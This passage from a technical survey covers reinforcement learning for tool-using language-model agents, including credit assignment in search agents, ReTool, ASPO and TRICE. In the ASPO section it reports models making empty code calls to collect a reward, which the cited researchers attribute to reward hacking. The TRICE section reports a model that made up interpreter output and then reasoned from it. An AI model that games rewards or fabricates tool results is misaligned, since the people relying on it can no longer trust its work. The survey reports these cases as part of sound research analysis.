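These methods differ in so many ways that comparing their scores doesn't show which choices matter. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou et al., October 2026) varied two of these choices separately. Every version used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 14,000 training questions, copy of Wikipedia and training budget, with GRPO and five rollouts per question. The basic reward was the word overlap (F1) between the agent's answer and the reference answer.

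The team built the questions from linked facts, so it knew which passages supported each sub-question. It compared three signals of progress. *Coverage* is the share of sub-questions for which the agent has retrieved the supporting passages. The second signal is a stricter version of coverage, which counts a sub-question only when the agent also has the evidence for the sub-questions it depends on. *Answer match* is 1 once any retrieved passage contains the reference answer, even if the passage is about something else.

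One question was which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search identified the king as Naratheinkha and found a passage placing Narathu in the Pagan dynasty, but no passage identifying Narathu as the king's father. Coverage was therefore 2/3, or 1/3 under the stricter version.

A search earns credit $e_t$ for raising the signal above its previous best. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of using this credit. The first adds it to the reward for the whole rollout:

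$$R = r + 0.25 \sum_t e_t$$

GRPO then shares the result among all tokens as usual, so step 4 of the invented rollout would still get as much as step 5. The second leaves the answer's advantage alone and adds a term only to the tokens of the search query:

$$A_{\text{query}} = A_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\, \frac{L}{|Q|}\, z(e_t)$$

Here $z(e_t)$ is the number of standard deviations by which the search's credit is above or below the average for searches at the same position across the rollouts. $L$ is the length of the whole tool call in tokens, and $|Q|$ is the length of the query. If one of five searches at the same position finds a third of the evidence and the others find nothing new, $z$ is +1.79 for that search and −0.45 for the rest. A rollout that found the same evidence one search earlier also gets −0.45 for this search, which is a weakness of comparing by position.

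The scores are average F1 over 3,197 questions from the seven collections that the Search-R1 team used. The last column shows the scores when the credits for individual searches were shuffled between rollouts.

| Signal | Added to whole rollout | Added to single search | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 | – |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |

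Training on the final answer alone scored 51.25. Adding coverage credit for individual searches raised scores by 3.1 points overall and by 4.8 on questions that need several facts. Shuffling the credit removed much of the benefit of coverage and all the benefit of answer match, which is good evidence that credit has to go to the search that earned it.

Most of the improvement came from correcting the credit in groups where the five answers got different scores, which already gave GRPO some signal. Coverage credit scored 54.02 when restricted to these groups, compared with 52.07 when restricted to groups where all five answers got the same score, which otherwise give GRPO nothing to learn from.

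The trained agent got better at finding evidence but showed little sign of using it better. On 1,200 further questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while searches per question rose only from 2.45 to 2.55. At the same level of coverage, its answers were not consistently better than those of the agent trained on answers alone.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that prerequisites help when credit goes to the whole rollout and hurt when it goes to single searches. This is much less certain. The benefit is under 0.2 points, well within chance for a test of this size. Some of the 1.4-point loss may be ordinary variation between training runs, because the two coverage signals differed at all in only 310 of the 7,680 rollouts the team checked. The study also averaged only about two and a half searches per question, so it provides little evidence about rollouts of ten steps or more.

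### When step rewards conflict with the outcome

A step reward reflects an assumption about what leads to success, and an agent can score well on it without succeeding. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to split its prediction of the final outcome into scores for single steps, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop using only those scores. The average step score kept rising, but the share of successful purchases rose at first and then fell.

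Reward-swap policy optimisation uses step scores only to find new behaviour, and never trains the main agent on them. It trains a copy of the agent on step scores for three updates, then lets the copy attempt tasks. It replaces the step scores on those attempts with the real outcomes and mixes the most successful attempts into the main agent's training data, where they make up an eighth of the total.

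With GRPO, this raised WebShop success from 65.1% to 70.6%. The copy needs extra training, but that doesn't explain the gain, because success was only 64.1% when the copy also trained on outcomes. Results varied by four to six points across three runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C³*, keep the outcome reward too, but correct the credit it produces. A set of rules flags invalid tool calls and repeated queries. In one PPO run, 29% of the tokens in flagged passages had a positive advantage, so training was encouraging them. C³ (confidence-guided credit correction) reverses those advantages:

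$$\tilde{A} = -\kappa\, q\, A \quad \text{if } A > 0$$

The severity $q$ is 1 for an invalid call or exact repeat and 0.5 for a near repeat. $\kappa$ is the average probability the model gave the tokens of that action. If $\kappa$ is 0.8, credit for the repeated search in step 4 falls from +1.73 to −1.38. The other nine steps keep their +1.73, so C³ removes credit from known mistakes but gives the good search no extra credit.

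Jian and colleagues also tried using the same flags as reward penalties in PPO, but this made repetition more common. The trained agent repeated queries on 0.47% of test questions, compared with 0.16% under plain PPO and 0.06% with C³. One likely reason is that PPO spreads a penalty to tokens outside the action that caused it.

Average exact match over the seven question sets was 47.8% for plain PPO, 47.1% with the penalties and 50.2% with C³. Repeated queries were too rare at test time for their removal to explain C³'s 2.4-point gain over plain PPO. About two-thirds of the gain came from one set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where plain PPO scored well below the model before reinforcement learning. C³ may have prevented some damage during training, but the reported error margins come from repeatedly sampling finished models and don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

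### What multi-turn training improves

If a shared score rewards bad steps along with good ones, training might raise success without making each step better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, on four kinds of task: crossing a grid with holes in it (FrozenLake), revising a program after seeing test results (DeepCoder-MT), calling tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL).

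Their main measure extends pass@k to pass@(K, T), the chance that at least one of $K$ rollouts succeeds within $T$ turns. With the full number of turns, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models at up to 128 rollouts. This differs from Yue and colleagues' results in single-turn mathematics, where the base models overtook the trained ones.

The advantage shrank or disappeared when turns were scarce. These are percentages for the 4-billion-parameter model with eight attempts:

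| Task | Turns allowed | Before training | GRPO | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| BFCL | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| InterCode-SQL | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

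Zhu and colleagues judged single steps by sampling 16 actions each from the original and trained models in the same situations. In FrozenLake, they calculated exactly how good each move was, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they counted the tests each program passed. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the programming ones. The programming measure may be a little unfair because it gives no credit for a faulty draft whose test results reveal the problem, but the FrozenLake measure doesn't have this limitation.

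The result reversed after mistakes. The team moved the FrozenLake agent further from its goal, or had a smaller model damage the program, and then compared the trained and original models' next actions. The trained model's action was better in 65.7% of the FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of the programming cases. After these setbacks, it completed 51.3% of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6% for the original, and 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. Its steps also compared better with the original's late in a rollout than early on. So the training mainly improved recovery from errors and persistence over long tasks. These errors were artificial, though, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder for it to notice.

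Better signals about individual steps helped in FrozenLake. GiGPO raised the smaller model's score to 38.4% with a quarter of the turns, and rewards based on the exact value of each move also helped. On BFCL, where nobody can calculate those values, GiGPO scored 3.4%, hardly better than GRPO's 2.5%.

BudgetMix, the team's method, still scores only the outcome. During training, it varies the turn limit from task to task, between 10% and 100% of the full limit, and tells the agent how many turns remain. An agent with few turns can't rely on repairing a careless start, so good early steps matter more to the final score. Across both model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat training with the full limit by an average of 7.5 points when agents had a quarter of the turns, and by a little over 1 point when they had all of them.

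## ReTool, trained to reason with a Python interpreter

In April 2025, ByteDance's ReTool scored much higher with a Python interpreter than the same model trained without one, even though a sufficiently patient reasoner could do without the interpreter. An interpreter returns only what follows from the program the agent wrote, whereas a search engine can supply facts that the agent has no way of working out. In August 2025, two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent published a theory of why tools help, with an experiment to support it.

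### Imitating code-using solutions first

Feng and colleagues built ReTool from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters. They gathered written solutions to mathematics problems and used human experts and DeepSeek-R1 to filter out the bad ones. They then automatically rewrote the solutions, replacing manual calculations with code snippets and their output. They discarded any rewritten solution with a wrong final answer and trained the model to imitate the rest.

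This stage matters because a reward for correct answers can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, skipped it with Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering. They prompted the models to use code and rewarded correct answers, but the models almost never ran code during their reasoning.

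In ReTool's second stage, reinforcement learning, the model reasons in text until it writes a marker that closes a block of code. A program then pauses the model, runs the code in an isolated environment, and pastes in the output or error message. The model continues and can run more code before it answers. The team used PPO with no drift penalty, based the reward only on the final answer, and masked the interpreter's output as Search-R1 masks search results.

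### AIME scores with and without code

These are average accuracies, in per cent, on two years of the AIME:

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Updates | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| After imitating code-using solutions | – | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 1,080 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| ReTool | 400 | 67.0 | 49.3 |

Both versions imitated solutions before reinforcement learning began, and the text-only version's solutions contained no code. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME 2024 score of the version with code by 26 points.

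The 27-point gap between the last two rows probably overstates what code adds, because 40.0% is a low score for a text-only model of this size. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0%, though with far more updates, and another text-only model, s1-32B, scored 56.7%. Feng and colleagues also trained the Qwen model that had imitated R1, which then scored 72.5% with code, but DeepSeek had already reported 72.6% for that model without code. The two teams may have tested under different conditions, but these figures show no sign of a 27-point gain.

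Attempts to repeat the recipe on smaller models have had conflicting results. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, raised Qwen3-8B from 43.8% to 67.5% on AIME 2024, using GRPO instead of PPO. Li and colleagues started with the same model at 64.2%, but imitating 2,000 short solutions that used code cut its accuracy to 22.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 25.4%. The teams' starting scores differ by 20 points for what should be the same untrained model. From the higher starting score, the gain to 67.5% would be only about 3 points.

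Newer models have surpassed all these scores. In 2026 Cheng and colleagues trained a code-using model with 4 billion parameters that scored 96.7% on AIME 2025.

### Shorter responses with more code

During ReTool's reinforcement learning, the average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, while the number of lines of code grew almost fivefold. By the end, about 98% of responses contained code, and the first snippet came earlier in the response.

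In one test problem, the model has to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whichever digit you change to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model reasoned in text and answered 5624. That number has the required property, since 1624, 5124, 5614 and 5621 are all multiples of 7, but it isn't the largest. After training, the model wrote a loop that tried digits from 9 downwards, and found the correct answer, 5694.

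The model also repaired its own code. In a problem about coins, it called a function it had not defined, got an error message, wrote "Oops" and defined the function in its next snippet. The imitation data included nothing specifically meant to teach this. In a later version of their paper, Feng and colleagues counted words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed snippet and the next one. By this rough measure, corrections peaked early in training and then became less common. The team attributes the decline to the model writing more code that worked the first time.

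Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for similar habits in three other models. They used a model to judge whether each response that included code showed checking of results, a change of course after a failure, setting of subgoals or working backwards from the goal. Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the three, changed course in 44% of its responses, compared with 9% and 7% for the others.

The team then added all four habits to the solutions that models imitate in ReTool's first stage. After reinforcement learning, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three mathematics tests from 44.7% to 49.5%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 74.0% to 65.6%. Qwen3-8B had already been through extensive reasoning training, and the new examples may have disrupted existing habits that worked better.

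### Lin and Xu's random oracle

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that a tool removes the limit on training described in *The Invisible Leash*. They use the version of the limit that counts a solution as reachable only if its probability is at least some small threshold $\varepsilon$.

The proof relies on a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box from cryptography. The box returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new input, and the same string whenever that input comes up again. Suppose a solution $y^*$ to a problem $x$ has to include the box's output. A model that can call the box gets the string for certain. The same model without the box has to guess it, so

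$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \times 2^{-m}$$

If the model with the tool writes this solution half the time and $m$ is 20, the model without it succeeds about once in two million attempts. If $m$ is 256, it succeeds about once in $10^{77}$. For any $\varepsilon$ between the probabilities of success with and without the tool, the solution is reachable with the tool and unreachable without it.

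This proves that such problems exist, but it has little bearing on mathematics. The box's output is random, so a model cannot derive it by reasoning, whereas the answer to a competition problem follows from the question. SHA-256, a real function that the box idealises, is a fixed procedure that a model could in principle work through in text. The proof also concerns only one exact piece of text, and a model without the tool might reach the same answer by writing different text.

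Lin and Xu's construction fits search better. They extend their argument informally to search engines, whose results a model would otherwise have to guess word by word. A model that never learned a singer's birthplace can't derive it, so the birthplace is much more like the box's output than a sum is.

They also claim in their theorem that every solution reachable without the tool remains reachable with it. They prove this only for solutions with a probability above zero, on the grounds that a model with a tool can choose not to use it. But a model that usually calls the tool has less probability left for solutions in text alone, and some of those may fall below $\varepsilon$. Training with the tool could therefore make some solutions unreachable while making others reachable.

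### A few lines of code in place of millions of steps

Lin and Xu's second argument, which is more relevant to real problems, is about length. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write. Writing out the checks themselves would take at least ten million tokens, and the models in their experiment could write only 16,384. They call a strategy feasible under a token budget if the model can carry out some version of it within that budget. If the written calculation grows with the size of the problem and the program doesn't, then for any budget there is a problem large enough that only the program fits.

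The program stays short only if it contains little data. A program that solves a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns must include a million coefficients, unless it computes them from a formula or reads them from a file.

The argument also compares two ways of carrying out the same method, but a problem may have a quicker method. To count the multiples of 7 up to ten million, a model could check every number, or it could divide ten million by 7 and round down to get 1,428,571.

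One of Lin and Xu's examples can also be solved without code. A polygon has $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of a different length $b$, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius $a + b$. The task is to count the pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model derived an equation in text, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and found 940 that work. The equation has a suitable solution exactly when one of the two numbers is below 6 and the other is above 6, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. With code, the model could solve the problem without finding this argument, which is useful even when a text-only solution would easily fit in the budget.

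Lin and Xu describe this use of code as turning an insight into a computation, and they identify two others. The model sometimes ran small experiments to test a guess. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, it worked out a candidate answer of √3 from a simple case, then computed the roots of other polynomials to look for a counterexample. Such tests can disprove a guess but not prove it. The model also used the interpreter for long calculations that it could do itself but might get wrong.

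### Up to 256 attempts per problem

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use code on 10,000 mathematics problems, with DAPO and eight attempts per problem. They also trained a text-only version with the same method and compared the two models' training curves.

Their pass@k results use a different baseline, labelled only "Qwen3 8B", which appears to be the model before this training. Its single-attempt scores of 63.3% and 51.8% on the two AIME tests nearly match the 64.2% and 52.1% that Li and colleagues measured for the untrained model. All figures in the table are percentages, and the hard set is 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems.

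| Test and model | *k* = 1 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, text only | 63.3 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024, trained with code | 78.3 | 88.3 | 93.1 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025, text only | 51.8 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025, trained with code | 68.4 | 87.9 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Hard set, text only | 35.9 | 51.5 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Hard set, trained with code | 51.3 | 68.7 | 78.0 | 82.0 |

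Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts amount to two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. The hard set is more informative. The model trained with code solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the baseline failed in all 256 attempts, and failed about nine (1.8%) that the baseline solved. The baseline is the same apparently untrained model, since it again solved 68.4% of the problems.

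Lin and Xu also tested whether code helps only with problems that suit a computer. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem in the hard set from 1, for abstract problems that computation can't solve, to 5, for direct applications of a textbook algorithm. On the least computational problems, those rated 2.5 or below, they report that the model with code led the plain Qwen3-8B by about 9 points at 256 attempts. This result needs checking, because the text and chart labels in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* are inconsistent about which curves show these problems. If the labels are right, the 9-point lead was on the most computational problems instead.

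In Yue and colleagues' text-only experiments, the starting models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts. That didn't happen with ReTool, so its main result is still notable. But the comparison combines the effect of having a tool with the effect of extra training. Separating these effects would require pass@k curves for the text-only trained model, or for the untrained model with access to code.

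Li and colleagues came closer to a fair test. They trained Qwen3-8B both ways on the same 2,795 hard problems, using Lin and Xu's method for the version with code:

| Test | Attempts | Trained without code | Trained with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 66.1 | 69.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 8 | 77.0 | 75.0 |

Code's advantage on a single attempt was 3 points on one test and 5 on the other, compared with 15 and 17 in Lin and Xu's pass@k results. With eight attempts on AIME 2025, the text-only model was slightly ahead. The training data differed from Lin and Xu's, and the comparison stopped at eight attempts, so the results at 256 are unknown. Still, these results suggest that much of the gap in the pass@k curves came from training rather than from the tool.

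### When a bonus for early code punishes correct answers

Models trained this way often reasoned in text for a long time and ran code only near the end. Lin and Xu hoped that earlier code would encourage more experimenting, so they first tried adding a bonus to the reward. For a correct response that uses code, leaving out a cap on the bonus, the reward was

$$R_i = 1 + \delta\, \frac{p_i - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{std}(p)}$$

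Here $p_i$ is the position of the first code in response $i$, and $\delta$ is a negative number, so code that comes earlier than average raises the reward. This looks harmless if $\delta$ is small. But suppose four responses in a group are all correct and $\delta$ is −0.1:

| First code at token | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.107 | +1.07 |
| 2,000 | 1.053 | +0.53 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0 |
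| 6,000 | 0.840 | −1.60 |

All four responses earned the same 1 for being correct, so the whole training signal comes from the bonus, as it can with LexiHorizon's bonus for extra searches. The last response is correct, but training pushes its probability down harder than that of a wrong answer in a group that is half right and half wrong, where a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller wouldn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would shrink by the same factor.

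Groups in which all eight attempts succeed are common once a model is good at its training problems. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, all eight attempts succeed 43% of the time. Wrong answers lower the group's mean reward, but a correct answer can still get a negative advantage. With seven correct answers and one wrong one, the mean reward is 0.875, so a correct answer with a reward of 0.840 is below the mean. In Lin and Xu's run with this bonus, the training reward collapsed.

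Their solution, *advantage shaping policy optimisation* (ASPO), leaves the reward alone. It calculates the advantage from correctness first, then adjusts it for correct responses that use code:

$$A_i = A_{\text{correct}} + \text{clip}\left(\delta\, \frac{p_i - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{mean}(L)},\; -k A_{\text{correct}},\; k A_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

$L$ is the lengths of those responses, and the clip function keeps the adjustment between the two limits. If the same four responses are in a group of eight where the other four are wrong, $A_{\text{correct}}$ is +1. With an average length of 10,000 tokens, $\delta$ = −2 and $k$ = 0.7, their advantages become +1.4, +1.2, +1.0 and +0.4. Responses with earlier code still get higher advantages, but no correct answer can fall below +0.3. If every response in the group is correct, $A_{\text{correct}}$ is 0, so both limits are 0 and the preference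 for early code has no effect.

ASPO made the model write code earlier and run it more often. On AIME 2025, the first code appeared around token 1,000 instead of around token 4,000, and the average number of code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median rose from 2 runs to 13. Accuracy stayed about the same, so these results don't support the hope that earlier code would lead to better solutions.

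Some of the extra code may also have been useless. Lin and Xu read many responses and found no trivial code written just to satisfy the incentive. When Li and colleagues used the same method on their own training problems, they found frequent empty calls, often little more than a single print statement, which they attributed to reward hacking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of the resources used in tool calling, found that attempts using more resources tended to be correct less often. Harder problems could explain part of this, because they lead to more tool calls and more wrong answers.

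## TRICE, and what tool training does to reasoning without tools

Lin and Xu's claim that a model given a tool can still reach every solution it could reach without one assumes that it reasons as well in plain text as it did before. But in May 2026 Cheng and colleagues found that just offering a model a tool can lower its accuracy, and that training it to use the tool can damage its reasoning without one. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reason at length, and called the trained versions TRICE (Textual Reasoning Interleaved with Code Execution).

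### Worse with a tool it hardly used

BeyondAIME is a set of 100 competition problems, harder than the AIME's. These are the accuracies of three untrained models over 400 attempts, in per cent:

| Model | Without Python | With Python available | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

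The smallest model's drop was 16 attempts and may be partly luck, but the 30B thinking model lost 32. The ordinary instruct model lost the most, so Cheng and colleagues' own table doesn't support their description of the sharp drop as a weakness of thinking models.

The 30B thinking model ran almost no code, so bad results from Python can't explain its loss. The main change was that the prompt now mentioned a tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *When Tools Get in the Way*, using easy questions that needed no tool, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Offering six models a related but useless tool cut their accuracy from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It could name an anemometer when it had no tool, but when offered a weather tool it replied that it could only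 provide weather information. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

Qwen3 presumably wasn't declining to do mathematics, so something else must explain its loss. The effect also varies with the software around the model. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), removing the tool descriptions lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons with one agent framework and raised it in three of four with another. In one comparison where accuracy rose, the model got 116 of 120 attempts right on the 2026 AIME, up from 104, but it failed every attempt at one problem, whereas with the tools it had solved all 30 problems at least once.

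When a thinking model does call Python, it often does so too late. One BeyondAIME problem is to count the different necklaces of 16 red and blue beads in which no three neighbouring beads have the same colour. Two necklaces count as the same if rotating or flipping one gives the other. The standard method is to count the arrangements that each of the 32 rotations and flips leaves unchanged, then average those counts. The untrained 30B model did this in text and got 2,420/32 = 75.625, which must be wrong because it isn't a whole number. It then ran code once as a check, but copied its mistaken assumptions into the program, which rounded the result down to 75.

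TRICE's 30B model used the same method but left the counting to Python, which counted 2,272 for the rotations and 544 for the flips. Their sum, 2,816, divided by 32 gives 88, the correct answer. *Beyond Accuracy* gives an example of the same late checking in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

### Pretending to run code

The team taught the models to use Python earlier by having them imitate solutions written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They chose problems that this teacher solved much more often with Python than without. Another possible teacher, MiniMax-M2.7, was about as accurate but wrote long, self-contained programs. A 4B student that imitated it made 1.2 Python calls per problem and wrote 68,000 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B writes short snippets that reuse earlier variables, and its student made 29 calls, wrote 37,000 tokens and was more accurate.

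The team then tested 4B students without Python. These are BeyondAIME percentages:

| Solutions imitated | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Cut off at the length limit, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 54.3 | 0 |
| Code-using only | 53.5 | 34.1 | 44 |
| Code-using and text-only | 53.0 | 49.0 | 19 |

Training the model to imitate only solutions that used code raised its score by 3 points when it had Python and lowered it by 20 when it didn't. The transcripts show why. In a problem about sums of signed powers of 2, the model wrote a program to explore small cases and, with no interpreter to run it, made up the output. According to that output, 31 can't be written as a sum of exactly four signed powers of 2, but 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31. The model treated the made-up output as evidence, wrote more programs and made up their output too, then repeated nearly the same line of code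 over 1,500 times until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens.

Every solution it had imitated showed real output after the code, and none showed how to continue without that output. Mixing in text-only solutions recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy with Python. Most of the remaining loss seems to come from attempts that didn't finish. If attempts that hit the limit were counted as wrong, both students got roughly 60% of their completed attempts right. Those attempts were probably on easier problems, so this doesn't prove that the students' reasoning was intact.

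### Too little imitation, and too much

The team next ran reinforcement learning from three checkpoints of the 30B model, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the imitation data. The runs from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints collapsed.

After one pass, the model had learned to call Python often but gained little from it, and its accuracy was lower than before. In a geometry problem, an early version called a tool by a name that didn't exist, got an error, imported the same library again and repeated the call. It continued this way for more than 80 calls in a row. Outcome rewards can strengthen such habits whenever the rollout happens to succeed.

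The failure after 16 passes is more surprising, because that version was more accurate than the one after 8. Large training runs use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to calculate the updates. Both use the same parameters, but small numerical differences make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch was about five times as large after 16 passes as after 8. Cheng and colleagues think the model had begun to copy accidental features of its teacher's writing. Tool results make the problem worse. Loss masking keeps them out of the update, but the model still has to continue from text it didn't write. This makes it more likely to produce very improbable tokens, where mismatches do the most harm.

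Three starting points are too few to establish the cause, but reducing the mismatch did help. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and training was steadier when the second program had to select the same ones as the first. The team also had to make only one update per batch of rollouts, because training collapsed with four. They now look at pass@k and response length when choosing a starting point, since they would have chosen the version that collapsed if they had looked at accuracy alone.

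### TRICE with and without Python

The final training used 4,325 olympiad-level problems, each in two forms, with and without Python. The reward depended only on the answer, so calling the tool earned no bonus. The accuracies below are in per cent. HMMT is a student tournament, IMOAnswerBench collects olympiad problems with checkable answers, and APEX contains problems that most open models fail.

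| Model | Python | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMOAnswerBench | APEX 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No | 82.5 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 |
| TRICE-4B | No | 79.2 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 5.6 |
| TRICE-4B | Yes | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 68.9 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | No | 88.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 0.0 |
| TRICE-30B | No | 89.2 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 |
| TRICE-30B | Yes | 99.2 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 16.7 |

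Only one text-only score fell, the 4B model's on AIME 2025. The team ran the model eight times on each of the 30 problems, so the drop from 82.5% to 79.2% amounts to 8 fewer correct answers out of 240. The recipe therefore largely avoided the loss that imitation alone had caused, and the text-only half of the reinforcement learning probably helped. But the team didn't train a model on the same problems without Python. Such a model might reason better in text than one trained with TRICE, which would mean that tool training still holds back text-only reasoning.

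With Python, the 30B model also beat a text-only Qwen3 model almost eight times its size, by 82.5% to 71.8% on BeyondAIME.

TRICE's training used only mathematics, but its models also improved in other subjects. The 4B model rose from 27.5% to 42.0% on FrontierScience, a test of scientific problem solving, from 64.4% to 68.8% on GPQA, and from 51.4% to 55.6% on programming problems. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to use Python, also with only mathematics problems. It scored 73.6% on questions from a range of subjects, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model without the tool. Giving the ordinary model Python without this training lowered its score to 52.3%. Both studies compare a trained model with the tool to an untrained one without it (TRICE's science scores apparently used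 Python), so neither separates the effect of the training from that of the tool.

Other work also found that the loss of text-only ability is avoidable. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), models trained to use tools, with credit assigned separately to segments of a rollout, matched their starting models on standard tests without tools. Whether tool training can improve tool-free reasoning depends on what the tool supplied. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) found that, without the tool, a model working with images kept gains that came from computation but not those that depended on information missing from its own view of the image.

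### Right angles and conflict

The damage to TRICE's early versions came from one-sided examples. In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (February 2026), Li, Yi and colleagues argued that the problem is more fundamental, because reasoning and tool use pull the same parameters in different directions. They trained search agents in the style of Search-R1 and calculated two gradients for each rollout, one from the reasoning tokens and one from the query tokens. Gradients of the same type from different rollouts pointed in similar directions, but the reasoning and query gradients were nearly at right angles.

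They read this as a conflict that forces training into a compromise. The geometry suggests something milder. Let $g_R$ and $g_T$ be the reasoning and tool gradients, $\phi$ the angle between them and $\eta$ the size of the step. A small update along both changes the reasoning objective by about

$$\eta\, g_R \cdot (g_R + g_T) = \eta \left( |g_R|^2 + |g_R|\,|g_T| \cos\phi \right)$$

At 90 degrees the cosine is 0, so for small steps reasoning improves as much as it would without the tool gradient. If the two gradients are equally long, reasoning gets half its normal improvement at 120 degrees and none at 180. We would expect the gradients of unrelated skills to be at about 90 degrees, since two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. Training both skills together can still slow learning if the total length of the step is fixed. With two equally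 long gradients at right angles, each skill then makes about 71% of the progress it would make alone.

Li and colleagues also looked for conflict in the agents' accuracy. They trained one copy on its reasoning tokens only, one on its query tokens only and one on both. For each question they estimated the log-odds of a correct answer, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, from 50 attempts. Their measure of interaction works out as

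$$\lambda = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{reasoning}} - z_{\text{tool}} + z_{\text{base}}$$

$\lambda$ is negative when training on both adds less than the two separate gains put together, as it did on most questions. The copy trained on both can still be the most accurate. For example, if the base model is right 20% of the time and each specialised copy 40%, adding the gains in log-odds would give 64%. If the copy trained on both reaches 55%, $\lambda$ is −0.37, but that copy is still the most accurate of the four. The gains can overlap because some questions need only a better query or a better reading of the passages, not both. That would also explain why the negative values clustered on questions that each specialised copy already answered well.

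Their experiment with separate parameters is better evidence. They froze the model and trained two small add-ons, one active while the model reasons and the other while it writes a query. Average scores on the seven question sets rose from 33.6% to 39.9% for a 3B instruct model and from 39.6% to 42.0% for a 7B one. A single add-on of the same total size did no better than ordinary training, so extra capacity wasn't the reason. The 7B base model gained more, from 35.0% to 41.6%, but Search-R1's PPO version of that model had already reached 43.1%. On a 14B model the gain was 1.7 points. Separation seems to help, but these runs lasted only 100 updates, and the same gap would appear if training both skills in shared parameters were merely slower, with no conflict between them.

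### Interference or a real trade-off?

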